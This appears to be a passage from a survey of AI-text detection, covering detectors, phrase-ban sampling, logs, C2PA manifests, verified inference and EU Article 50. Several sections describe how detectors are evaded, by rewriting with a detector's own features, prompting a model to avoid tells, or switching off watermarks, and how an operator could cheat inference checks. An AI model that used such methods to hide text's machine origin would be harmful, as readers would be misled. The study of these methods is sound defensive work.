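Guo, Wang and colleagues tried to make statistical detection less sensitive to decoding. Most words in a text are predictable, so averaging over all of them dilutes the evidence. In a comparison of human news with text from Llama 3 8B, the least likely 15% of tokens were on average 9.7 times as probable in the machine text as in the human text, compared with 1.4 times for the remaining tokens.

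Their method, Uncertainty++, has three steps:

1. It ranks the tokens by their probability under a reference model and keeps only the least likely, 13% of them in the main tests.
2. It compares their average log-probability with that of redrawn tokens, as Fast-DetectGPT does for the whole text.
3. It adds the average Rényi entropy at those positions, H = log(Σ p(v)^α) / (1 − α). This is a variant of ordinary entropy in which α controls how much the most likely words count.

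The entropy is meant to stabilize the score. If a penalty makes the software pick a rarer word, the log-probability at that position drops. The entropy at that position stays the same because it depends only on the preceding words, though the entropy at later positions can change.

The table gives AUROCs for text by GPT-5, with the much older GPT-J as the reference model.

| GPT-5 text | Fast-DetectGPT | Uncertainty++ |
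|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Computer science | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Abstracts reworded by GPT-5 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Abstracts reworded by Phi-2, a small model | 0.72 | 0.86 |

Guo, Wang and colleagues also varied the temperature, top-p and frequency penalty for the abstracts. The older methods got worse as the penalty increased, while Uncertainty++ stayed fairly stable. Across these settings, its AUROC averaged 0.12 higher than that of Lastde++, the strongest older method in their main tests.

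This is encouraging, but it is hard to say which part of the design produced the result. In a test on Reddit text, leaving out the entropy lowered the AUROC by only 0.01, while using all the tokens lowered it by 0.07. That test did not vary the penalty, so the entropy may matter more when a penalty is applied. Each set had only 150 human texts, so a 1% false positive rate would mean misclassifying one or two of them. The GPT-5 results are all AUROCs, which don't show how many AI texts the method would detect at that rate.

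*Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) presents SurpMark, a detector that uses the order of surprising and predictable words. Machine text tends to return to a very predictable word right after a surprising one. SurpMark sorts tokens into six or seven levels of surprise and counts how often one level follows another. It then checks whether these counts are closer to those from a collection of human texts or a collection of machine texts.

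SurpMark had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81 on news, stories and encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-5-Chat. Binoculars scored 0.50 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.43, no better than guessing, although Fast-DetectGPT had reached 0.82 on GPT-5's abstracts in the other study. The two teams used different prompts, kinds of text and versions of GPT-5. Chen and Khisti also used a smaller reference model and found that most older detectors improved with a stronger one. A claim that a detector works on GPT-5 therefore means little unless it also specifies the kind of text and the reference model.

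### What a flag is worth

Real collections often contain text that people and models have both worked on. *Decoupling Content and Expression* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on essays, paper introductions, stories and news. The detectors had to catch text whose content came from a model, even if it had been rewritten to sound human, without flagging human work that a model had only polished. At a false positive rate of 5%, the statistical detectors Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught 47% and 44% of the model-generated content. Two older trained detectors caught only 10% and 8%, so training alone does not make a detector better than a statistical one.

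Bao and colleagues raised the rate to 59% by having a model restate each text in simple language and scoring that version along with the original. The simple version keeps the content but removes much of the style, which rewriting can easily change.

As with the teacher's essays, the value of a flag depends on the share of machine text in the collection, but it also depends on the detection rate. Suppose an editor checks 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are machine-written, using a detector with a 1% false positive rate. The detector wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 human texts, whatever its detection rate.

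| Detection rate | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are right | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 90 | 91% | 100 |
| 20% | 200 | 90 | 69% | 800 |
| 1% | 10 | 90 | 10% | 990 |

A change in the model's decoding settings can lower the detection rate, and so move the editor down this table, without any visible sign. The detector still flags 90 of the human texts, but it catches fewer of the machine-written ones. At a detection rate of 1%, a flag carries no information, because 10% of the flagged texts are machine-written, the same share as among all the texts. Under a repetition penalty, Binoculars' detection rate could be even lower.

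A lower detection rate also makes unflagged texts harder to interpret. When the detector catches 90% of machine-written texts, about 1% of the unflagged texts are machine-written. When it catches only 20%, the share is 8%, hardly lower than the 10% the editor started with.

The assumed false positive rate can be wrong too. Mady and colleagues tested an earlier version of their detector on academic writing, using a threshold they had fixed in advance. The detector caught 99.98% of the machine texts but also flagged 10.6% of the human paragraphs. At those rates, the editor would get about 1,000 correct flags and 953 wrong ones, so only about half the flags would be right. Testing the detector on a few hundred human texts of the same kind would reveal an error rate that high before anyone was accused.

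## Checking how far detectors depend on stylistic tells

A trained detector may learn little more than the phrases that models overuse. If so, a publisher who bans those phrases to improve the prose could accidentally disable the detector. Whether that happens depends on how much other evidence the text contains.

### How much more often models use certain words

The best-known measurements come from Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), who counted words in 14 million biomedical abstracts from PubMed for *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*. They compared each word's frequency in 2024 with a prediction based on its frequency in 2021 and 2022. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted, and "underscores" in 11 times as many. Common words can't increase by such large multiples, but the share of abstracts containing "potential"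 was still 4.5 percentage points above the prediction. The words that surged during the Covid pandemic were subject words such as "respiratory", whereas nearly all those that surged in 2024 were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs.

The team's journal version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), concludes that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts were processed with a language model. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) tighten such estimates in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with a predicted 33%. Even if models put "these" in every abstract they touched, they would be adding it to only 67% of those abstracts, since the other 33% would have contained it anyway. The 17-point rise therefore means models touched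 at least 17/67, or 25%, of all abstracts. With larger groups of words and full papers, the estimate for that month was 89%. This method estimates the share of a whole collection that models touched, but can't identify the individual papers.

The excesses are far larger in fiction. For *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had models write 2,000 stories each and divided each phrase's frequency in the stories by its frequency in human writing. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models the titles and abstracts of real research papers and had them write the rest.

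| Word or pattern | Where it appeared | Times as frequent as expected from people |
|---|---|---|
| "Elara", a character's name | Stories by Gemma 3 12B | 85,513 |
| "heart hammered ribs", leaving out small words | Stories by Gemma 3 12B | 1,192 |
| "delves" | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | 28 |
| "rather than" | Papers by GPT-6-sol | about 18 |
| "It's not X, it's Y" | Output of some models | 6.3 |

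Stylistic tells differ between models and change over time. GPT-4o used "rather than" no more often than people did in 2019, but the phrase's frequency in published papers on language technology rose sevenfold between 2019 and 2026. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes a comparison of texts about diabetes, in which ChatGPT tended to use "glucose" and Gemini "blood sugar". A detector that relies on the tells of 2024 models could therefore miss text from newer ones.

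The habits may come from training on human preferences. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that the raters behind public preference data favour the phrase "rather than", as do the open models trained to imitate such raters. But preference training didn't make the phrase more common in the one open model whose training stages they could compare, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

### How Antislop removes a phrase

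Paech and colleagues built Antislop to improve prose. "Slop" is their word for patterns that models repeat until readers notice.

The simplest remedy is to ban the first token of each unwanted word, but if a model builds "catatonic" from "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token. vLLM's banned-word setting avoids this by blocking only the last token. But with a longer phrase, this can leave the model with no natural way to finish after "voice barely above a".

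The Antislop sampler waits until the whole phrase has appeared:

1. The model writes as usual while the sampler checks the text against a list of words, phrases and sentence patterns.
2. When a listed pattern appears, the sampler goes back to the pattern's first token.
3. It lowers that token's probability to p_new = p_old · 10^(−10s), where the strength s runs from 0 to 1.
4. It applies a min-p filter and draws again.
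5. If it draws the same token again, it accepts the phrase at that point, which prevents an endless loop.

A strength of 0 changes nothing, and a strength of 1 divides the probability by ten billion. Paech and colleagues give an example with "tapestry" on the list, a strength of 0.2 and a min-p setting of 0.1. A user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model has written "The art of". "Tapestry" has a probability of 99%, and the runner-up, "Mural", has 0.05%. The sampler divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, which gives 0.99%. Min-p then removes every token below a tenth of that, including "Mural", so the model still writes "Tapestry".

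Suppose a story has reached "The city was a rich", and the next word is "tapestry" with 40% probability or "mix" with 20% (invented figures). Dividing the probability of "tapestry" by 100 reduces it to 0.4%. "Mix" is now the most probable word, so min-p removes every word below 2%, including the cliché "tapestry".

Paech and colleagues tested lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns on Gemma 3 12B, with 1,000 pieces of writing for each condition. GPT-5 graded the writing.

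| Method | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0% | 68 |
| Antislop sampler | 100% | Above 68 |
| Fine-tuning with FTPO | 83–92% | 67–69 |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 81–82% | 55–63 |
| Token ban, 8,000 patterns | not stated | 28 |

The token ban made the writing repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. A language model assigned all the quality scores, and Paech and colleagues recommend repeating the test with human raters.

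The sampler's main drawback is that it slows generation, because it throws away text and writes it again. Output per second fell by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst cases, since few users need such long lists.

Fine-tuning moves the extra computation into a single training run. Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) trains on the points where the sampler backtracked. For example, where the model was about to write "Elara", FTPO raises the scores of "Nadia", "Freya" and other suitable names above it. A penalty keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values. DPO, a standard method of training on preferred and rejected text, has no such separate penalty and did more damage. With FTPO, Gemma's test scores in mathematics and general knowledge stayed within about 3 points of the original. Llama 3.3 70B was more easily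 damaged, so the team trained only its last layer, which removed 66% of the patterns.

After FTPO, Gemma's list of overused words was closer to those of human authors than any other tested model's list was. But FTPO had trained Gemma on such a list, so this is weak evidence about the rest of its style. Paech and colleagues ran no detector on the output of either method and left AI-text detection to future work. The likely effect on detection has to be inferred from studies that examined detectors directly or changed a model's style in other ways.

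### What trained detectors respond to

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a way to list the reasons for a detector's verdict. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down another network's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. A language model described what activated each feature, and the team kept the features whose descriptions predicted their activity well. A simple classifier then took a weighted sum of these features.

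The team applied this to general text and peer reviews of AI research papers. In the reviews, many of the most influential features were single words or formatting marks.

| Feature | Human reviews containing it | Model reviews containing it |
|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold headings | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| The word "potential" | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | 78,205 | 10,209 |
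| "Seem" or "seems" used to give an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |

Surface features are enough to detect AI text in such a narrow setting. A classifier that counted only punctuation, function words and grammatical forms detected every GPT-4o review at a false positive rate of 1%. Dugan and colleagues suspect that quirks of the collection made the task artificially easy.

On general text, similar counts did much worse. At a false positive rate of 5%, they caught only 34% of machine texts in a collection the classifier had not trained on. A fully trained detector fell from 99% on familiar text to 53% on the same new collection. The best result on that collection, 89%, came from features of the underlying language model before it was trained to detect AI text. The detector had evidently learned some clues in training that didn't carry over. Some influential features in these classifiers were plainly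 accidental, such as software licences and the phrase "As an AI language model".

*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) compared 80 linguistic features in training and test texts. Changes in pronouns, verb tense and the passive voice helped predict how well a detector would perform on new text, but the features that mattered differed between detectors, so they don't all depend on the same tells.

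To test what happens when the clues are removed, Dugan and colleagues also had a language model lightly rewrite 2,500 machine texts from each collection. Simply asking the model to make the text sound human changed at most 8.7% of the verdicts to "human". Giving it the detector's own active features over three rounds changed 60–100% of them. Instructions that named well-known AI writing habits were much less effective than the detector's own list, so the clichés that annoy readers overlap only partly with the features these detectors use.

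This is the best evidence that a trained detector can depend on narrow clues. However, each list came from the detector under attack, so a different detector might still have flagged the text. The descriptions also explained verdicts on general text less well than verdicts on peer reviews. The correlation between a feature's weight and the effect of removing it was 0.36–0.62 for general text, compared with 0.69–0.81 for reviews.

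### What remains without the familiar phrases

Machine text also differs from human text in grammar and in how predictable its words are. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) reports that human journalists use rare constructions more often, while models use basic clause patterns more often and join more clauses together. Removing a few hundred phrases would leave most of the models' sentences unchanged.

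*SV-Detect* (2026) describes a detector that uses a language model's internal activity. Its developers tested how well simple counts of words and punctuation could match its performance. The counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.76–0.82 on one benchmark and 0.88–0.91 on another. The full detector did better on both, so surface style accounts for much of the signal but not all of it.

Garcés Arias and colleagues showed with their two-measure classifiers that predictability can help identify AI text without a phrase list. Most of the models they tested are now old, so such classifiers may do less well on text from current ones.

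Bao and colleagues used plain-language restatements, which remove almost all of a text's style. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC for recognising model-generated content was 0.80 when it was given only the restatements, compared with 0.71 for the original wording. Some of the evidence is evidently in a text's content, which a phrase ban hardly changes.

Expert readers use a similar mixture of clues. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often write with language models to judge 300 articles, half of them machine-written, and to explain each decision. Their majority vote was wrong once. They cited vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and the style of quotations in 22%. Four people who didn't use models for writing did no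 better than chance, though they were nearly as confident.

Russell and colleagues then turned the experts' reasons into a guide and had OpenAI's o1-pro write articles that avoided the tells it listed. The table shows the share of machine-written articles that were detected.

| Detector | Ordinary o1-pro articles | Articles written to avoid the tells |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five experts | 97% | 100% |
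| Pangram, a commercial detector | 100% | 90% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 77% | 47% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 87% | 23% |
| Binoculars | 73% | 7% |

Each figure comes from 30 articles, so one article changes it by 3.3 percentage points. But the drops for the last three are too large to be due to chance.

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars measure only predictability and don't check for a list of phrases, so the instructions must have made the wording less predictable throughout. That is a much broader change than banning clichés. Pangram's result shows that a trained detector can still catch most articles that lack the familiar tells.

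The experts adapted too, citing vocabulary in 57% of their correct explanations for ordinary o1-pro articles and 42% for the altered ones. One expert, who took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, caught none of the altered articles, but the group succeeded because its members looked for different things.

### What a phrase ban probably does to detection

For a statistical detector, the effect should depend on how many words the sampler replaces. In the weather example, replacing "overcast" with one of the other four words lowers the log-probability by 1.13 on average. The summed log-probability of 200 tokens has a standard deviation of 9.9, so each replacement lowers Fast-DetectGPT's z by about 0.11. Replacing two clichés would lower z by only about 0.2, but replacing twenty would lower it by 2.3.

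Banning a short list of tiresome phrases would therefore probably have little effect on such a detector. A very long list could have a large effect, since Paech and colleagues report that the sampler may then backtrack hundreds of times in a single piece of writing.

For a trained detector, the choice of patterns on the list matters more. Banning "Elara" and "voice barely above a whisper" would not remove the bold headings that give away a machine-written peer review. If the list covered the detector's main clues, detection could fall sharply until someone retrained the detector on the new output, as happened with text written under repetition penalties.

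Banning one phrase may also leave the habit behind it in place. When GPT-6-sol revised its own papers, its use of "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 per 1,000 words, but its use of "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that the model seldom swapped one for the other within a sentence, so the contrasts mostly reappeared in other sentences.

The same reasoning applies to a model fine-tuned with FTPO, except that the change would not be visible in its decoding settings. In either case, an operator who needs the output to stay detectable should run the detector before and after adding the list.

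### Human writers who sound like a model

People also use the words that models overuse. If human habits had not changed, about one in 28 of the 2024 abstracts containing "delves" would have contained it anyway, as would two in three of the December 2025 abstracts containing "these". A rare word can be strong evidence that a model had some part in a text, but a common one is very weak evidence, even if it is on every list of tells.

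Expert readers make this mistake too. When the experts in Russell and colleagues' study wrongly flagged a human article as AI-generated, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the writer had used words such as "delve" or "crucial". The expert who relied most on such words wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one round, while the experts' majority vote flagged none.

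Sentence patterns are no more reliable. *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (Liebergall, 2026), a *Fortune* article, reports that *Barron's* found the "it's not X, it's Y" pattern in 208 documents in a year. We can't tell from the count how many of them a model wrote. *Not X, but When* (2026) examined a similar construction in Mandarin. The contrast served a real purpose in 64% of the human uses and 46% of the models' uses, so checking for a purpose only weakly separates human from model text. The human figure is also based on only 33 uses.

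The human baseline is also changing. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that people have begun to copy models' vocabulary in speech, and other evidence that writers deliberately avoid it. Mezeklieva (2026) studies this avoidance in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*. Copying leads detectors to wrongly flag more human text, and avoidance makes a lack of tells weaker evidence that a person wrote the text.

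In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as AI-written, but they rarely flagged essays by American eighth-graders. This is probably because many of the detectors measured how predictable the writing was, and a smaller vocabulary makes writing more predictable.

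Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite result in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*. They built detectors from a large sample of essays for the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, and found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. The two results are compatible because Liang and colleagues tested general tools on a kind of writing those tools may never have been trained on, whereas the GRE detectors were trained on the kind of essay they judged. Bias therefore has to be measured for each detector and each group of writers. For example, Russell and colleagues measured low false positive rates on professionally edited American articles, and we can infer little from those rates about a foreign student's essay.

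Newer evidence makes the question harder to settle. Before 2023, biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers contained far fewer of the marker words than papers from English-speaking countries. Holzwarth and colleagues found that by 2025 the words were about equally common in both groups. They estimate that a model had helped with 37% of that year's papers from English-speaking countries and 72% of those from the other countries.

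A perfectly accurate detector of AI assistance would therefore flag non-native authors about twice as often, and many of them may have used a model only to correct their English. Comparing how often a detector flags each group can't reveal bias, because the groups differ in how much they use AI. A fairer test uses essays that non-native authors wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when hardly any could have come from a chatbot.

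## Showing origin with logs, signatures and verified inference

Watermarks and post hoc detectors rely on a text's wording to identify its origin, so editing, low entropy and unusual decoding settings can all cause errors. A record made while the model is running avoids this problem. But in many cases only the deployer can make the record, keep it and let others check it.

### Searching a provider's log

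Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed that a provider store everything its model writes and search this log when someone questions a text. They had trained a paraphrasing model that defeated most detectors. Since a paraphrase keeps most of the meaning, they looked for similar texts instead of identical ones:

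1. The provider stores each output in a form that is easy to compare, such as a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When someone submits a text, the provider converts it in the same way and finds the most similar entry in the log.
3. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the provider reports a match.

The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for answers of about 300 tokens from GPT-2 XL. BM25 is a standard search method based on shared words, and P-SP compares meanings. DetectGPT is the predecessor of Fast-DetectGPT.

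| Method | Original answers | Heavily paraphrased answers |
|---|---|---|
| Search of 3,000 logged answers, BM25 | 100% | 98% |
| Search of 9,000 logged answers, BM25 | 100% | 95% |
| Search of 9,000 logged answers, P-SP | 100% | 75% |
| Green-list watermark | 100% | 56% |
| DetectGPT | 75% | 8% |

Real logs are much larger, and a larger log contains more texts that resemble a human one by chance. Suppose 1% of human texts match something in a log. If the log grew a hundredfold with entries just as likely to match, about 63% would match at the same threshold. To keep false matches rare, the provider has to raise the threshold as the log grows, and then misses more paraphrases. Krishna and colleagues enlarged a log from 1 million to 15 million outputs, a number that a popular chatbot could produce within days. The detection rate for paraphrases fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for book-style passages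 and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia-style passages.

Short or repeatedly reworded texts are harder to find in logs. BM25 found less than a quarter of the paraphrases when it had 20 words to search for, and it worked best with 50 or more. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut the accuracy of log searches by 75%. It is unclear how much of the original meaning survived the paraphrasing.

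As with a watermark, proofreading can produce a misleading match, because the log will contain a nearly identical copy of what the student wrote. The provider could recognise such cases by also searching users' requests, but it would then have to store them.

Privacy is a bigger problem for logging than storage. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that logging ChatGPT would take 5 terabytes a month, about as much as a portable hard disk holds. But according to the European Commission's study, storing every output would conflict with users' right under EU data protection law to have their conversations deleted. Even a search tool that returns only yes or no can leak information, because an outsider can submit guesses about what someone else's conversation contained.

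Storing fingerprints instead of full texts would reduce this risk. The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the exact text. It reveals almost nothing about a long text, but it can identify only exact copies, because changing one comma produces a completely different code. A list of numbers that represents the text's meaning can also match reworded copies, but for the same reason it may reveal what the conversation was about. BM25, the more accurate search method in the table, needs the words themselves.

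A provider can log text generated through its API without the deployer's help, because the text comes from the provider's own servers. It can't log what an open-weight model writes on someone else's machine, though the deployer running the model can keep its own log. The Commission's study predicts that schools will make more use of closed AI systems whose logs teachers can read. Those logs would show what a student did in that system, but not whether the student used another chatbot at home.

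### Signed metadata

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for signed records of where content came from. Each record, called a manifest, contains statements about the content (for example, that a particular AI system generated it), a hash of the content and a digital signature. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature and a matching hash show who signed the record and that the content hasn't changed since, but not that the signer's statements are true.

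Unlike a watermark, a manifest is equally reliable whatever the text's length or entropy. But it is far more fragile, because after even a single typo is corrected, the text no longer matches the hash.

A PDF, Word document or web page can hold a manifest alongside its text. When a reader copies a paragraph, the copy includes the characters and perhaps their formatting, but not the manifest. OpenAI notes that metadata can also disappear when people upload, download, convert or screenshot a file.

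Version 2.4 of the standard has three methods for attaching a manifest to text, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library. One puts the manifest in the code of a web page. Another puts it in a comment or header block, which suits program code and configuration files. The third hides it among the characters of plain text.

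Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, explain how the hidden version works. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally choose between versions of the character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so C2PA's method turns each byte of the manifest into one variation selector. These selectors stay with the text when someone copies all of it.

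Constable and Hadley object that this use breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. Unicode's technical committee had already advised against a similar proposal for invisible AI labels, partly because such characters can interfere with text search and display. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another software library, C2PA's specification reserves the method for cases where no other is feasible. The hidden manifest is also easy to lose by accident. It is lost when a page is printed and scanned. Someone who copies one paragraph may miss the hidden characters, and even if they copy them, the hash of the full text won't match the excerpt.

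The manifest can instead stay in an outside database, as C2PA's guidance suggests for formats that can't hold one. Copying the text then can't destroy the record, but a checker still has to find the right entry. Searching by hash finds only exact copies, and searching by similarity is prone to the same errors as log retrieval.

Anthropic watermarks text and adds C2PA manifests to supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images. It offers a free tool for checking the manifests. The watermark also covers supported Claude models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, while manifests are added only on platforms where Claude can create files. An answer copied from a chat window therefore carries only the watermark.

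For text from an open-weight model, the deployer has to create and attach the manifest. A deployer who refuses can publish the text without it.

### Rerunning the model

Verified inference checks whether a server ran the model and settings its operator declared. The obvious way is to rerun the model with the same prompt and sampling seed, the number from which software generates its random draws. In principle, every token should match.

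In practice, small rounding differences make inference hard to reproduce exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding and produced 80 different answers.

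Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for such differences. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer into the model together, which is faster than writing the answer again. At each position, the checker recreates the random numbers from the seed and works out which token the declared sampler should have chosen. With Gumbel-max sampling, which vLLM uses even without a watermark, this is the token v with the highest value of ℓ(v) + T·g(v). Here ℓ is the model's score, T is the temperature and g is random noise from the seed. If the server reported a different token, c, the checker records the gap

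d = [ℓ(v) + T·g(v)] − [ℓ(c) + T·g(c)].

A rounding difference can change which token is selected only when two tokens are almost tied, so the gap d is small. A different model or sampler often produces large gaps. The checker caps extreme gaps and averages d over many tokens.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched when the server had followed the declared settings. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method detected a wrong seed or a model compressed to 4 bits after 100 to 500 tokens, with an AUROC close to 1. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on a mixture of chips, the standard version of the method could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0.

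The wrong-seed test is the closest to the case where someone has switched off a watermark. A Gumbel-max watermark takes its random numbers from the key, so a checker with the key should be able to replay the draws in the same way. For designs that add fresh randomness, such as TextSeal2, the checker would also need a record of that randomness. If the server used ordinary random numbers instead, its choices would match the replay only by chance.

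Replaying the model can provide far more evidence than a watermark detector. Suppose a watermarked 200-token text has only 20 tokens where the model had a choice, each between two equally likely words. The text scores only 0.7 standard deviations above chance on the Gumbel-max test. A checker who replays the model can see which 20 tokens had a choice. A server with the watermark off would match the key's selection at about ten of them, and at 18 or more only about once in 5,000 attempts. But the checker needs the exact prompt, the unedited answer and the model, while the basic watermark test needs only the text and the key.

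### Checking the model's internal values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks the model's internal calculations instead of its random draws. After every 32 tokens, the server records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and compresses them to 258 bytes. A checker runs the text through the declared model and compares the resulting values with the recorded ones, mainly by counting how many differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size.

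| Comparison | Mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different chips or software | At most 28 |
| Cut-off for rejecting the record | More than 38 |
| Same model with an altered prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

Honest and altered runs differed so much that the method made no errors in these tests. Smaller changes are harder to catch. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect.

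A more serious limit for text provenance is that TOPLOC can show that a model processed a text, but not that the model generated it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an operator can run any text through the model and record the resulting values. An essay written by a person would pass, because the values are correct for that essay. Token-DiFR would reject nearly any such essay of reasonable length, because the person's word choices would not follow the random draws.

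The two kinds of check can work together. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a reasoning model partly on computers the organisers did not control. Checkers used TOPLOC for the calculations and separate tests for the sampling. Checking the calculations was up to 100 times as fast as generating the text. The checkers could test only a random selection of the work, because operators didn't know which answers would be checked and lost their reward if they cheated.

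### Proofs and secure hardware

An outsider can use these methods only on open-weight models, because rerunning a model requires its weights. A zero-knowledge proof could remove this requirement by showing that a calculation is correct without revealing the weights, but it is still far too slow. Ong and colleagues calculate from published speeds that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to check.

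Secure hardware is much faster. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. The processor produces an attestation by computing a hash of the software it has loaded and signing it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A checker compares this hash with the hash of published software, such as a version that always applies a watermark. If the protected program also signs each answer, the checker can link a particular text to that software.

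The checker doesn't need the weights, but has to trust the manufacturer and the processor's protection. Researchers have extracted secret keys from some secure processors, and a deployer who owns the machine has plenty of opportunity to try. The attested software also has to fix or record the settings of each request, because vLLM lets a request turn the watermark off. Even a record that the watermark was on may not be enough, because Anthropic warns that text from six older Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark when the temperature, top-p or top-k differs from the default.

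Karvonen and colleagues have not tested Token-DiFR with speculative decoding or strict output formats, both common in real products. They also warn that a customer who can't control the seed can check only greedy answers, so an operator could run the declared model for those and a cheaper one for everything else.

A cooperating deployer could use secure hardware, or replay on a random sample that the checker chooses, to show that it ran the declared sampler with the watermark on. This would be useful to an auditor or to a customer who has paid for marked text. It would not cover a second server that the deployer kept out of the scheme. It also could not help with an anonymous article from someone who never took part, because the checker would have no prompt, seed or attestation to examine.

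### Proving who wrote or published a text

Publishers can sign the content they stand behind. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, reports that the BBC, Adobe and several camera makers have adopted C2PA to label the origin of images. The Commission's study describes AMP, a 2020 proposal in which publishers sign a manifest for each item and store it in a database that web browsers can search. The same approach could work for articles, letting readers confirm that a news report came from the newspaper it names, whatever software other people use to generate fakes.

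A newspaper's signature on an article doesn't prove that a person wrote it. The newspaper can sign text that a model drafted, and if the manifest names a human author, that is only the newspaper's claim. The signature identifies an organisation that readers can hold responsible, which is often what they need to know about a news report. It is less useful to a teacher, who needs to know who did the work.

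Evidence of human authorship has to come from the writing process. A teacher can ask for drafts, look at a document's editing history or talk to the student about the essay. Drafts and editing histories are weaker evidence than they seem, since a model can write drafts and a person can type out a model's text. Supervised writing is much stronger evidence, but it takes staff time and suits only short pieces.

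These methods also put the burden of proof on honest writers. Recording every keystroke is intrusive, and a student who wrote an essay on paper or lost the early drafts may have no evidence of having written it. Publishers have to protect their signing keys, replace stolen ones and sign again after every correction. If readers began to distrust unsigned text, anonymous writers and small publishers would suffer most, and the distrust would extend to nearly everything written before such signatures existed.

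## Setting and meeting legal duties when inference software is open

Whoever runs a model can usually decline to mark its text, keep a log or sign anything. A law can require these steps only if it puts the duty on somebody who can carry it out and whom an authority can find. For text, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act puts most of the burden on the company that offers an AI system under its own name, even if another company made the model inside it.

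### Providers and deployers under Article 50

Under the consolidated law in the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers of systems that generate text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible".

Deployers have a separate duty to tell readers when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest was generated or altered by AI. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

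The legal roles of provider and deployer don't depend on who controls the decoding loop. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer takes responsibility for deciding whether and how to use a system, which requires no technical control. So a company that runs an open-weight model behind its own chatbot, though commonly called a deployer, is normally a provider in law and has to mark the text.

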